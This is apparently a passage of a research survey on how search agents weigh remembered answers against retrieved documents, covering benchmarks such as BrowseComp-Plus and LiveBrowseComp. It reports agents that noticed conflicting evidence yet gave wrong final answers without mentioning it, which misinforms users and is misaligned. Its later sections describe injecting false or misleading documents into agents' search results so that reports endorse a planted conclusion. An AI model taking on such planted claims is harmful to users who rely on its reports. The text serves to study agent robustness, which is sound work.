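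A user who gets a bad answer can start a fresh chat, which removes the transcript but leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined 81 trivia questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered wrongly and kept getting wrong as the conversation continued. Asking again in a fresh chat corrected none of them, which is unsurprising because it recreated the conditions in which the model first made the mistake. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording, so text in the context could override most of these errors even though they were in the weights.

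### Pages found but not opened

Pagadala and colleagues also had Qwen3.5 and Nemotron run their own searches on 100 questions. Each search returned five results with short previews, and the agent could search and open pages for up to 20 rounds. The replayed answer was more tentative this time ("My best guess without searching is…").

With the wrong guess in the conversation, Qwen3.5 gave that answer to 10% of questions instead of 2%, and Nemotron to 21% instead of 3%. Accuracy changed less, rising from 13% to 19% for Nemotron and falling from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5. Repeating Qwen3.5's run without changes shifted its score by four points, more than this drop. The replayed guess seems mostly to have displaced other wrong answers.

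There was also little sign that the guess redirected the search. The first 50 pages that Qwen3.5 retrieved with the guess differed from those in a run without it about as much as two runs without it differed from each other. Luna behaved very differently in the fictional worlds. A *BrowseComp-Plus* question contains many clues, so the agent has other things to search for, and 20 rounds give it time to recover from a bad query. The models, the retriever and the source of the claim also differed, so we can't infer from either result how often a typical agent would go wrong.

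Returning more results is the usual remedy for a missed document, but it did not reliably improve answers when Pagadala and colleagues tested it with the wrong guess still in place. Raising the number of results per search from five to 20 increased recall of gold documents by 8.6 points, but agents did not open a gold page more often (a change of −1.0 points). Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with an interval from −5.0 to 6.0, so a modest benefit is still possible.

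To find out where the benefit was lost, they intervened at different points on 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. In one condition, they put a gold page at the top of the first search results. Qwen3.5 still opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 40% of runs without the wrong guess and 36% with it, and Nemotron did so in 38% without it and 46% with it. In other conditions, they skipped the search results and put either the decisive evidence or a neutral passage that didn't help answer the question into the agent's instructions. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

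| Comparison | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Gold page listed first, against unaided search | +22.0 (6.0 to 38.0) | +10.0 (−4.1 to 25.0) |
| Decisive passage delivered, against unaided search | +57.1 (42.6 to 70.0) | +26.0 (10.0 to 42.0) |
| Decisive passage delivered, against neutral passage | +51.0 (35.4 to 66.0) | +22.4 (7.7 to 40.0) |

The last row is the fairest test of the evidence, because the agent received extra text in both conditions. For both agents, showing the model the text directly helped much more than ranking the page first. It also changed when the agent saw the evidence and saved it from having to find the relevant lines, so the agent's failure to open the page explains only part of the difference. A production system could not do this, because it would have to know which passage was decisive.

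### Searches that end without an answer

Nemotron answered correctly in only 21 of 52 runs when it had search tools and the decisive passage was in its instructions from the start. Given the same questions and passages without search tools, it was correct 89% of the time. In 19 of the 51 search runs that finished without a technical fault, it searched for all 20 rounds and then returned nothing, even when asked for a final answer. It was right in 21 of the 26 runs where it gave a readable answer. The main problem was that it didn't stop searching, which can be explained without a wrong memory or a wrong claim in the conversation.

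An agent can look resistant to a wrong starting answer because it fails to give a readable answer. In the unaided runs of this smaller experiment, Nemotron never repeated the wrong guess, compared with 21% of the time in the larger one. But 68% of the smaller experiment's unaided runs had no readable answer. Pagadala and colleagues had switched off the model's thinking mode and shortened its permitted output, which may be why it failed to answer so often.

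Scoring rules can also exaggerate the effect of a hint. In a side experiment with a small model, Pagadala and colleagues counted 154 correct responses out of 400 without a hint and none out of 400 with one. Every response marked wrong contained the correct answer, followed by a source label that the prompt had requested but the scoring program wasn't set up to handle. With the label removed, all 800 responses were scored as correct.

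Other agents also have trouble stopping. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on *BrowseComp-Plus* and found that they often retrieved useful evidence early, then kept searching with little benefit. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro made eight searches and then neither answered nor declined. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents with 7 to 8 billion parameters that were told their action budget tended to answer on the last permitted action, regardless of what they had found. Raising the budget from eight actions to 16 delayed their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth without making them more successful.

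It is harder to establish how many failed searches go wrong at the start. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes most failures on BrowseComp to errors in early exploration, and warns that after a wrong first direction, more searching may only increase the agent's confidence in it. *DeepRewind* (2026) likewise found that an agent committed prematurely more often when it started from an implausible belief. But in *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), experts marked the decisive error in 1,243 failed searches, and 45.9% of those errors fell in the final third of the run. The most common cause, at 27.2%, was mishandling candidate answers. The study included only failures whose decisive error was visible in the record. It may under-represent early mistakes, because an agent that sets off in the wrong direction and never comes near the answer may leave no such error.

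### Beliefs that nobody planted

Both November studies supplied the starting answer in the conversation, but Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, looked for wrong beliefs that agents already held. The tasks came from three multi-step sets, BrowseComp, GAIA and MoNaCo. Each model first answered without looking anything up, then said whether it stood by its answer. A question counted as a conflict if the model stood by a wrong answer. The controls were questions where it stood by a correct answer or had no firm answer. Five agents then worked on both groups of questions without being reminded of their earlier answers. The table gives accuracy as a percentage for two of the task sets.

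| Model running the agent | MoNaCo, wrong belief | MoNaCo, control | BrowseComp, wrong belief | BrowseComp, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.1 | 50.2 | 29.4 | 28.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 | 14.0 | 55.2 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.9 | 42.4 | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.1 | 40.0 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 30.2 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 7.1 |

Wrong beliefs appear to hurt most agents on MoNaCo and to help some on BrowseComp. The make-up of the controls could explain both results. On MoNaCo, GPT-5 had already answered 308 of its 433 control questions correctly from memory, so the controls were bound to look easier. On BrowseComp, it had no firm belief about 1,208 of the 1,215 questions available as controls. Questions on which a model has a firm belief, even a wrong one, may concern more familiar subjects than those on which it has none. Sun and colleagues acknowledge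 that the two groups may differ in difficulty. Comparing firm wrong beliefs with no belief, on questions matched for difficulty, would better measure how memory affects a search.

In their selection step, GPT-5 gave a closed-book answer to 1,223 of the 1,266 BrowseComp questions but stood by only 58 of those answers. Pagadala and colleagues replayed wrong answers without asking the model whether it believed them, so many of those may also have been guesses. Models vary a lot in how many of their answers they stand by, though. Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B, a different model from the Nemotron in the replay experiments, stood by 955 of its 1,050 answers.

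Sun and colleagues focused on whether agents notice a conflict and tell the user about it. GPT-5 judged each run from its record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90 out of 100 on BrowseComp for noticing conflicts during its runs, yet none of its wrong final answers there mentioned one. The judge gave credit only for naming a specific disagreement or alternative, not for "I don't know" or "please verify". It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 70% of a deliberately difficult sample.

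In runs that ended with a wrong answer, mentions of the correct answer were most common in the first tenth of the run. Some agents apparently came across the right answer early and moved on. Some of these mentions will be coincidences, especially when the answer is a short number.

### Telling agents to seek counter-evidence

One possible remedy is to tell the agent to look for evidence that it is wrong. Xiao and Yu tried two instructions with the false user hint in place. One was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering. The other was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. The table shows, in points, how much each instruction changed the agents' accuracy and how often they opened opposing evidence.

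| Model | Search for evidence against: opened | Search for evidence against: accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |

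Telling agents to search for contrary evidence almost eliminated the harm from a wrong starting answer for Sol, whose problem had been its queries. Telling them to read both sides helped less, perhaps because an agent that has seen only one candidate answer can follow that instruction without searching again. GLM-5 gained 30.1 points while opening hardly any more opposing evidence, so the instruction must have changed how it weighed what it was already reading. MiniMax opened more opposing evidence but became less accurate. It already tended to choose the wrong answer after reading both sides, and Xiao and Yu don't establish why the instruction made this worse.

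*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) tested similar advice in a game where a model tries to find a hidden rule. The model sees three numbers that fit the rule, proposes other triples, and learns whether each one fits. Models tended to propose triples that fit their current guess, which rarely exposes a guess that is too narrow. Prompts to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average rate of finding the rule from 42% to 56%. Those averages match the results for the six models that reasoned at length before answering. Among the five that didn't, one of the two prompts lowered the average from about 19% to 13%. The game is also easier than a search because its feedback is always true, whereas a search for contrary evidence can turn up a page that is wrong.

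Pagadala and colleagues had less success with an instruction to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis and test it against the evidence. They tried the instruction on nine questions with supplied passages, which half of the time didn't settle the question. With it, Nemotron answered correctly 29 times out of 72 instead of 31, repeated the replayed answer 10 times instead of 12, and declined to answer 13 times instead of twice. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated the replayed answer once instead of nine times, but gave other wrong answers 26 times instead of three.

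Sun and colleagues prompted agents to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion and to report any remaining uncertainty. On MoNaCo, the share of GPT-5's wrong answers that acknowledged a specific conflict rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, while its accuracy on the conflict questions fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. The first measure covers only wrong answers, so an agent that added a specific caveat to every answer would score just as well, but those caveats wouldn't help users tell which answers to doubt.

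## What agents do when the supporting documents are missing

An agent can also start with the right answer in memory and then find nothing to support it. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026), which also introduces a new benchmark, tests whether search agents discover answers or mainly use the web to check answers they already have. The study measures what models can answer without tools, has them search a corpus with no supporting documents, and traces where their queries come from.

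### Searching a stripped corpus

In the closed-book test, each model had four attempts at a question, which counted as answered if any attempt was right (a measure called pass@4). Across 24 combinations of model and benchmark, scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score on BrowseComp, 44.5%. Guessing inflates pass@4 scores, because a model with a 10% chance of being right on each attempt has a 34% chance of being right at least once in four independent attempts.

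For the second test, the researchers removed all the labelled evidence and gold documents, about 5% of the corpus, from the *BrowseComp-Plus* index. The remaining documents were either irrelevant or "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't support the answer. The models could still search as usual. The table shows pass@4 as a percentage.

| Model | Closed-book | Searching the stripped corpus |
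|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with a search tool and a corpus stripped of the supporting documents than with no tool. Some unlabelled documents may still have contained answers, but that would have raised the scores with search.

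*LiveBrowseComp* attributes the fall to what it calls intrinsic knowledge dependence, in which agents think of an answer from memory and search mainly to confirm it, so the search goes wrong when no confirmation is available. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but they also show that agents rarely stuck to what they remembered. MiniMax could answer 44.5% of the questions correctly from memory, yet it gave the right answer to at most 8.0% after searching. This is fairly reassuring for anyone who wants the corpus to control the answers, because removing the documents also removed most of the correct answers.

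### Why correct answers disappeared

The hard negatives may have persuaded agents to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Agents may also have declined to answer because they found no support. *LiveBrowseComp* reports only the share of correct answers, and its grader marks a refusal as incorrect, so its scores don't show how often each happened.

Some models often decline to answer. When Pagadala and colleagues supplied passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, Gemma declined 57.8% of the time, Qwen3.5 41.8%, gpt-oss 31.9% and Nemotron 0.6%. Each model had already answered these questions wrongly without documents, so it was right to decline. Models might decline less often when they know the answer.

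A model that declines to answer may still have an answer in memory. Given those passages and no earlier answer in the conversation, Gemma declined 383 questions. When the researchers inserted Gemma's closed-book answer as a confident earlier reply, it gave that answer to 160 of them. Gemma's answers were wrong in this case, but a model could also decline when it has a correct answer in memory.

Agents can also lose a correct answer when the supporting documents are still in the corpus. In another test, Pagadala and colleagues put a tentative correct answer in the conversation before the search began. Qwen3.5 finished with the correct answer only 46% of the time and Nemotron 34%. Some of the runs that didn't finish with the correct answer will have ended without a readable one, so some failures on the corpus without the supporting documents may have been of this kind too.

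The instructions in *LiveBrowseComp* are another possible cause. The closed-book prompt told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. The default search prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid "unsupported speculation", and an agent that ran out of steps had to answer from the information it had gathered. A model that followed both prompts would guess in the closed-book test and avoid guessing in the search test. Kimi had its own search prompt, so the default wording can't explain its low scores.

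Two more runs would help separate these explanations. One would repeat the closed-book test with the cautious wording of the search prompt. The other would remove the hard negatives and leave only irrelevant documents. If scores stayed just as low without the hard negatives, misleading documents could not be the main cause.

An agent searching the open web rarely finds nothing to read. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) studied agents looking up information on business websites. In about 99% of the runs where an agent hit a dead end on a site, it answered anyway. Training knowledge supplied 7–10% of the finished text whether or not the site was easy for agents to use, but the share from web search rose from 12% on easy sites to 25% on difficult ones. The agents made up for the missing information with third-party pages, though looking up a business is much easier than answering a BrowseComp question.

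### Success without a gold document

In August 2026, *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* reported results in which memory seems to play only a small role. The six agents it tested on the full *BrowseComp-Plus* corpus ranged in accuracy from 38.0% (gpt-oss-120b) to 74.1% (GLM 5.1). Accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with how much of the labelled evidence an agent retrieved, but only 0.16 with the amount of text in its context.

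The researchers also compared agents on the same question, because a correlation across six agents could simply mean that better models are better at everything. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others didn't. Agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't.

The 2.2% is accuracy on a single attempt by an agent that has searched and missed the gold documents, so it isn't directly comparable with the closed-book scores of 20% to 44%, even though both studies tested Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The closest figure in *LiveBrowseComp* is the 6.2% average from the stripped corpus, where agents had four attempts at each question. At 2.2% per attempt, four independent attempts would give a correct answer to at most 8.5% of questions. The two studies used different questions and instructions, but in both,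 agents seldom reached the right answer without a supporting document.

The researchers take the 2.2% as evidence that retrieving gold documents is not just a sign of what the model already knows. However, as with query expansion, a remembered answer can lead an agent to the gold document. Suppose an agent remembers the answers to 25 of 100 questions, types each answer into a query and retrieves a gold document every time. All 25 count as successes with a gold document, so the agent's accuracy without one could be zero even though it remembered a quarter of the answers. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate an agent's skill at writing queries from its use of prior knowledge in those queries.

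In one of its own examples, the answer was the mountain bluebird, and the clues described the state of Idaho. Kimi K2.6 checked candidate states and capitals, including Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix, against the clues until it reached Idaho. The documents confirmed the answer, but the candidates presumably came from the model's memory. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted the remaining clues to fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal.

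All six agents used the same retriever, but the average share of gold documents each found ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%. The difference must therefore come from how they searched. A model with broader knowledge has more good candidates to search for, and researchers could measure this effect by checking how often the right answer appears in a query before any retrieved document mentions it.

### Counting queries that come from the model

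The third test in *LiveBrowseComp* comes closer to that measurement. The researchers labeled a query model-originated if its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a search result. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% in later rounds.

Some of these queries may not have come from memory. The two categories don't cover queries built from clues in the question. An agent may also work out a search term from the documents. If it reads that a company opened in 1998 and closed eleven years later, it may search for 2009, a year that first appears in its reasoning but follows from what it read. The word counts by Ning and colleagues also couldn't separate memory from the user's own wording.

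*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used finer categories. It turned 1,350 search runs into graphs whose links show whether the content of a query or an answer came from the question, from earlier results or from neither. It counted content from neither source as prior knowledge. A language model drew many of the links, and these matched human-drawn links well, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1.

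They then combined three features of each graph, including its use of prior knowledge, into a score to predict whether the answer was correct. On one benchmark, a correct run outscored an incorrect one 84.0% of the time when the score counted only prior knowledge that fed into the answer, and 77.7% of the time when it counted prior knowledge anywhere in the run. So a guess that the agent tests and drops seems to matter less than one that reaches the answer unchecked. A high share of model-originated queries therefore doesn't show that a search is going badly.

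An agent can go wrong if it ignores the results of its checks. In one run that Sang and colleagues examined, an agent connected the clues to Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic without any evidence. It then kept collecting information about them, even though some of what it retrieved contradicted the question.

*LiveBrowseComp* also measured how often agents used the supporting evidence they retrieved. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM 5.1.

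These rates probably make agents look more careless than they are. Documents in this corpus average 5,179 words, according to *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, and a search result often shows only an excerpt, so an agent may retrieve a document without seeing the part that matters. Agents also retrieve the same evidence repeatedly and have no reason to mention it each time. In the six-agent study, 20–29% of search steps returned only evidence the agent already had, and 6–23% returned something new. GLM 5.1 had the lowest rate of evidence use in one study and the highest accuracy in the other, so an agent with a low rate can still answer well.

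### Questions about recent facts

*LiveBrowseComp* introduces a benchmark designed to keep models from answering from memory. Each of its 335 human-written questions depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The researchers took the facts from databases of news, films, video games, security flaws, sports results and earthquakes, and left out famous events. One question describes a film made by two companies, one named after a budgeting method from the 1970s. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026.

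Reviewers discarded a question if they could find older pages to replace all the recent ones, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes. Without search, every model answered fewer than 2% of the remaining questions. With search, 11 models had average accuracies per attempt of 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The researchers report a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but their table shows drops of 27 to 36 points for nine models, 23.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 13.8 for DeepSeek v3.2.

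Human searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. The researchers conclude that the new questions are no harder and that the models scored lower because they could no longer rely on memory. This is supported by how quickly agents finished. They completed many BrowseComp questions within very few turns, as they would if they already suspected the answer, but rarely did so on the new benchmark.

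However, if lost memory caused the drop, models that knew more of the BrowseComp answers should have lost more points. MiniMax had almost twice GLM 5.1's closed-book score but lost slightly fewer points (32.4 versus 34.1). Across the six models with both figures, the correlation between closed-book score and drop is only about 0.3. Six models are too few to be conclusive, but these results give the explanation little support.

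*LiveBrowseComp* also argues that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new benchmark was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only 11 models, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Much of the gap also comes from one model, DeepSeek v3.2. Without it, the published scores of the other ten give a rank correlation of about 0.92.

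Leaked answers may raise BrowseComp scores even when a model doesn't rely on memory. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's search can return web pages that contain a benchmark's answers. BrowseComp's answers have leaked online, while answers to newly written questions haven't yet. The top score on LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* page had reached 92.1% by November 2026, but we can't tell from the score alone how much of it came from discovery, memory or leaked answers.

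Two other benchmarks also test models on new facts. For *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 400 English and 400 Chinese questions whose answers depend on facts from 2026. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 46.2% of the English questions correctly with search and 9.0% without it. The drop on new facts repeated, with three models scoring 23 to 28 points lower than on BrowseComp. But DeepSeek v3.2, which had the smallest drop on *LiveBrowseComp*, had the largest on *EvoBrowseComp*.

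The test set-up may explain part of the drop in both studies. *EvoBrowseComp* limited agents to 40 tool calls, and one DeepSeek model exceeded that limit on 75.5% of the English questions. *EvoBrowseComp* also took its BrowseComp scores from developers' reports, and the developers may have used more generous settings. Its scores for DeepSeek v3.2, 51.4 on BrowseComp and 65.0 on the Chinese version, are identical to those in *LiveBrowseComp*, which may therefore also have taken some scores from developers' reports. *LiveBrowseComp* ran its agents without the context-management methods that many commercial agents use, so a comparison with developers' scores would overstate the drop.

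Search agents can find facts outside the model's internal knowledge when the clues are easier to follow than BrowseComp's. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested models on 200 questions about news from November and December 2025. Without search, they answered 3.5% to 21.5% correctly, partly through good guesses. Many correctly named the CIA as the agency behind a strike on a Venezuelan dock, apparently because of its history of covert operations. With up to five searches and five page visits, DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy in thinking mode rose from 10.0% to 84.5%, so most of its correct answers must have come from the search.

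## What agents conclude when the documents are changed

Since the 2020 index swap, researchers have tried several other changes to the documents that models search. They have renamed everything in a corpus, made every document false, added a few misleading documents to ordinary search results, and supplied facts that changed after the model's training.

### Renaming every person and place

Lewis and colleagues swapped versions of the same encyclopedia from two different years, so most of what their model remembered was true in both. In *SYNTHWORLDS*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) set out to build a corpus that a model could remember nothing about. They took a connected set of facts from Wikidata and gave every person, place and organization an invented name of the same kind. For example, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes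 the University of Metrovale. They also shifted all the dates by 39 years. A language model wrote the pages with the invented names, then put the real names back to make a second corpus with the same sentence structure. Each corpus has more than 6,000 pages.

To check whether the new names hid what the pages were about, the researchers told a model that the renamed pages described real things and asked it to guess which. They removed every page whose subject it guessed correctly.

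If *P*<sub>R</sub> is a model's score on the corpus with real names and *P*<sub>S</sub> its score on the one with invented names, the knowledge advantage gap is the difference:

$$\text{KA} = P_R - P_S$$

Each of the 1,200 questions combines facts from two to four pages. One question is "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?", and the answer is George Vancouver. In the renamed version, Ryan Reynolds becomes Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis. Both versions need the same reasoning, so the gap in performance between them measures how much the model gains from what it already knows about the names.

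Without retrieving documents, the six models scored about 20 out of 100 with real names and almost nothing with invented ones, a gap of about 20 points. A single round of retrieval raised both scores but widened the gap, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models alternated between reasoning and retrieval, the gap was narrower than without retrieval, by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini. When Gu and colleagues gave the models the right pages mixed with distractors, the gap disappeared or reversed.

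It may seem odd that documents can make memory more valuable, but a simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose that a question needs two facts, that the retriever finds each page with probability *r*, and that a model reading real names can supply a missing fact from memory with probability *k*. It then answers correctly with probability (*r* + (1 − *r*)*k*)², compared with *r*² when the names are invented. With *k* at 45%:

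| Chance of finding each page | Correct, real names | Correct, invented names | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (closed-book) | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| 60% | 61% | 36% | 25 |
| 80% | 79% | 64% | 15 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Without a retriever, a model has to remember both facts. With a mediocre retriever, it often has to remember only one, so knowing just one helps more. A reliable retriever finds both, so memory adds nothing. The real retriever also found fewer of the right pages when the names were invented, which would widen the gap. That retriever used GPT-5-mini to index both corpora, so the model's memory may have helped there too.

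Gu and colleagues also gave agents a navigation task, in which they had up to 30 steps to get from one page to another by clicking links. When the agents saw only the links, the gap in success rate was about 30 points for GPT-5-mini and two versions of Kimi K2, and about 20 for the other three models. Letting the agents read the pages narrowed the gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini.

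The agents' written reasoning suggests that the advantage came from what they already knew. One agent trying to reach the page on the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, so its page probably links to pages about Brussels, although no page the agent had visited mentioned Belgium. When the agents saw only links, in 48% of its steps GPT-5-mini named an entity it had not yet seen, and Gemini did so in 60%. When they also saw the page text, the rates fell to 35% and 15%.

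However, these rates are a poor measure of how much memory helped. Gemini's rate fell by three-quarters, while its gap closed by only about a third. A model can also choose a link based on its memory without writing down what it remembered.

The model's memory mostly agreed with the pages that had real names and contained no relevant information for the others, so the model had no reason to doubt what it read in either corpus. The gap therefore shows how much a correct memory helps a search, but not how much an incorrect one hurts it or what happens when the memory is right and the pages are wrong.

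### A new false document for every query

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine with a language model to test how agents handle wrong pages. The language model wrote one document in reply to each query, and the researchers set the probability that the document would be true, relevant and from an apparently trustworthy source. The 12 systems tested were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and six systems based on smaller open models. Under each of seven conditions, every system answered 200 questions from *BrowseComp-Plus* and 200 from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from Wikipedia. That made 33,600 runs, each limited to 100 tool calls.

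When every document was false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of the 200 HotpotQA questions correctly. With no search tool, it had answered 65.5% correctly, or 11 more questions. On *BrowseComp-Plus*, the 12 systems averaged 0.3%.

The result on *BrowseComp-Plus* is also a useful check on the method, because it shows that the false documents rarely revealed the right answer. But GPT-5-mini could answer only 2% of those questions from memory, whereas GPT-5 answered 26% from memory in Chen and colleagues' tests. A larger model might still answer some questions correctly on this benchmark too after the documents are changed.

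Some correct answers on HotpotQA are lucky guesses, because about a fifth of the questions ask for a comparison, such as which of two things came first, and a guess has a good chance of being right. Without searching, SpiqaDR, a system with 3 billion parameters, answered 57% of the comparison questions correctly but only 11% of the rest. GPT-5-mini had much more internal knowledge and, at medium effort, correctly answered 60% of the non-comparison questions without searching.

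Systems answered correctly about as often with false documents as with irrelevant ones. Across the 12 systems, average accuracy on HotpotQA was 33.8% when every document was false and 35.0% when every document was about something else. Wrong answers were much more common with false documents, at 43.7% compared with 29.2%. So false documents seldom replaced a correct answer that a system would have given with irrelevant ones. They mainly led systems to give a wrong answer where they would otherwise have declined, run out of tool calls or failed to produce a readable answer.

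More reasoning effort did not make memory more dependable in these runs. At high effort, GPT-5-mini answered 68.5% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without search, but at most about 48% with false documents. (Figures for individual systems combine the two benchmarks, so the 48% is double the combined score. This is a close estimate because hardly any of the correct answers came from BrowseComp-Plus.) With false documents, it gave a wrong answer in only 8.2% of its runs across the two benchmarks, but in 63.5% it used all 100 tool calls without answering. Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained to search, gave a wrong answer in 89.5% of its runs.

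Rousseau and colleagues didn't make the false documents agree with one another. An agent that looked up a director's birthplace twice might have read Oslo the first time and Lima the second, which would be a good reason to trust neither. The researchers also asked for severe errors, and the people who checked a sample found some of them easy to recognize. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5-mini can hold on to well-known facts when its sources are visibly unreliable, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would accept a false account that its sources consistently supported.

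Agreement among the true documents seems to help agents when only some documents are false. When each document had a 50% chance of being false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort answered 68.2% of the questions on the two benchmarks correctly, compared with 81.0% when all the documents were reliable. The true documents came from the same evidence and supported the same answer, so an agent that searched several times could identify that answer.

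### One false conclusion, introduced at different stages

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, did use a coherent alternative. They studied deep research agents, which search at length and then write a report. For each of 100 research tasks, they defined one false conclusion and added documents supporting it to the agent's search results, leaving the rest of the search unchanged. They tested two open-source agent frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each, and counted how many reports endorsed the false conclusion. Reports that only mentioned it or argued against it did not count.

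When the researchers added no misleading documents, no report reached the false conclusion. When they added one, 54.7% of reports did on average. Adding more made little difference, as the rate peaked at 61.0% with three documents and fell to 58.3% with five. Rank also made little difference, with a rate of 66.2% when the documents came first in a list of results and 64.5% when they came last.

Timing mattered much more. The table gives the percentage of reports that endorsed the false conclusion, averaged over the three models.

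| When the documents first appeared | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search results | 53.3 | 27.7 | 40.5 |
| During later searches | 49.7 | 38.7 | 44.2 |
| Just before the agent wrote its report | 83.3 | 87.7 | 85.5 |

An agent that reads a false claim early has time to find evidence against it. It may also lose track of the claim, especially in WebThinker, which compresses what it reads into notes and drafts the report section by section. The adoption rates don't show which explanation is right. Only the first would be reassuring, because an agent that loses track of early false claims could lose track of early true corrections in the same way.

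For the main comparison between frameworks, Zhu and colleagues split the adoption rate into two parts:

$$\text{adoption rate} = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The first factor is the share of tasks on which the agent retrieved at least one misleading document. The second is the share of those tasks on which the agent endorsed the conclusion in its report.

| Model | Framework | Retrieved | Adopted once retrieved | Adopted overall |
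|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro | DeerFlow | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | WebThinker | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | DeerFlow | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | WebThinker | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | DeerFlow | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | WebThinker | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |

With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker did better than DeerFlow mostly because it was less likely to retrieve the changed documents. With Qwen, WebThinker retrieved them as often as DeerFlow but was less likely to accept their claims. However, the difference with Qwen was only ten tasks out of 100 and could be due to chance.

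All three models could recognize the false documents when asked to judge them. The researchers had kept a document only if five models with search tools, including these three, all judged it misleading. Telling the models to verify important claims during their research helped only partly, lowering DeerFlow's adoption rate from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

The experiment shows less about the role of memory. The control runs show that the agents did not reach the false conclusions on their own, but not how often the agents' internal knowledge contradicted those conclusions. Some of the conclusions were about things that don't exist, so a model would have no specific memory of them to contradict a document. In that respect, the test resembles the one on Atlas, where the model had few of the 2020 answers in memory and answered from its index.

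Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one misleading document and 54% when given three. The researchers couldn't alter Gemini's web search, so they supplied the documents as the user's files, which an agent might reasonably trust more than a web page.

### Facts that changed after training

The closest successor to the world-leaders test is *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026), which uses facts that actually changed between January 2024 and October 2025, in areas such as company leadership and sports transfers. Each entry in its corpus has a subject, a relation, an object and a date. One set of entries tracks the title of world's richest person, which passed from Elon Musk to Larry Ellison on 10 September 2025 and back the next day.

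The test used three older models whose training data ended in 2023. Some questions were about a single date in 2024 or 2025, which the corpus covered. Others, such as who was the richest person in March 2014, were about events before 2024, which the corpus did not cover. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

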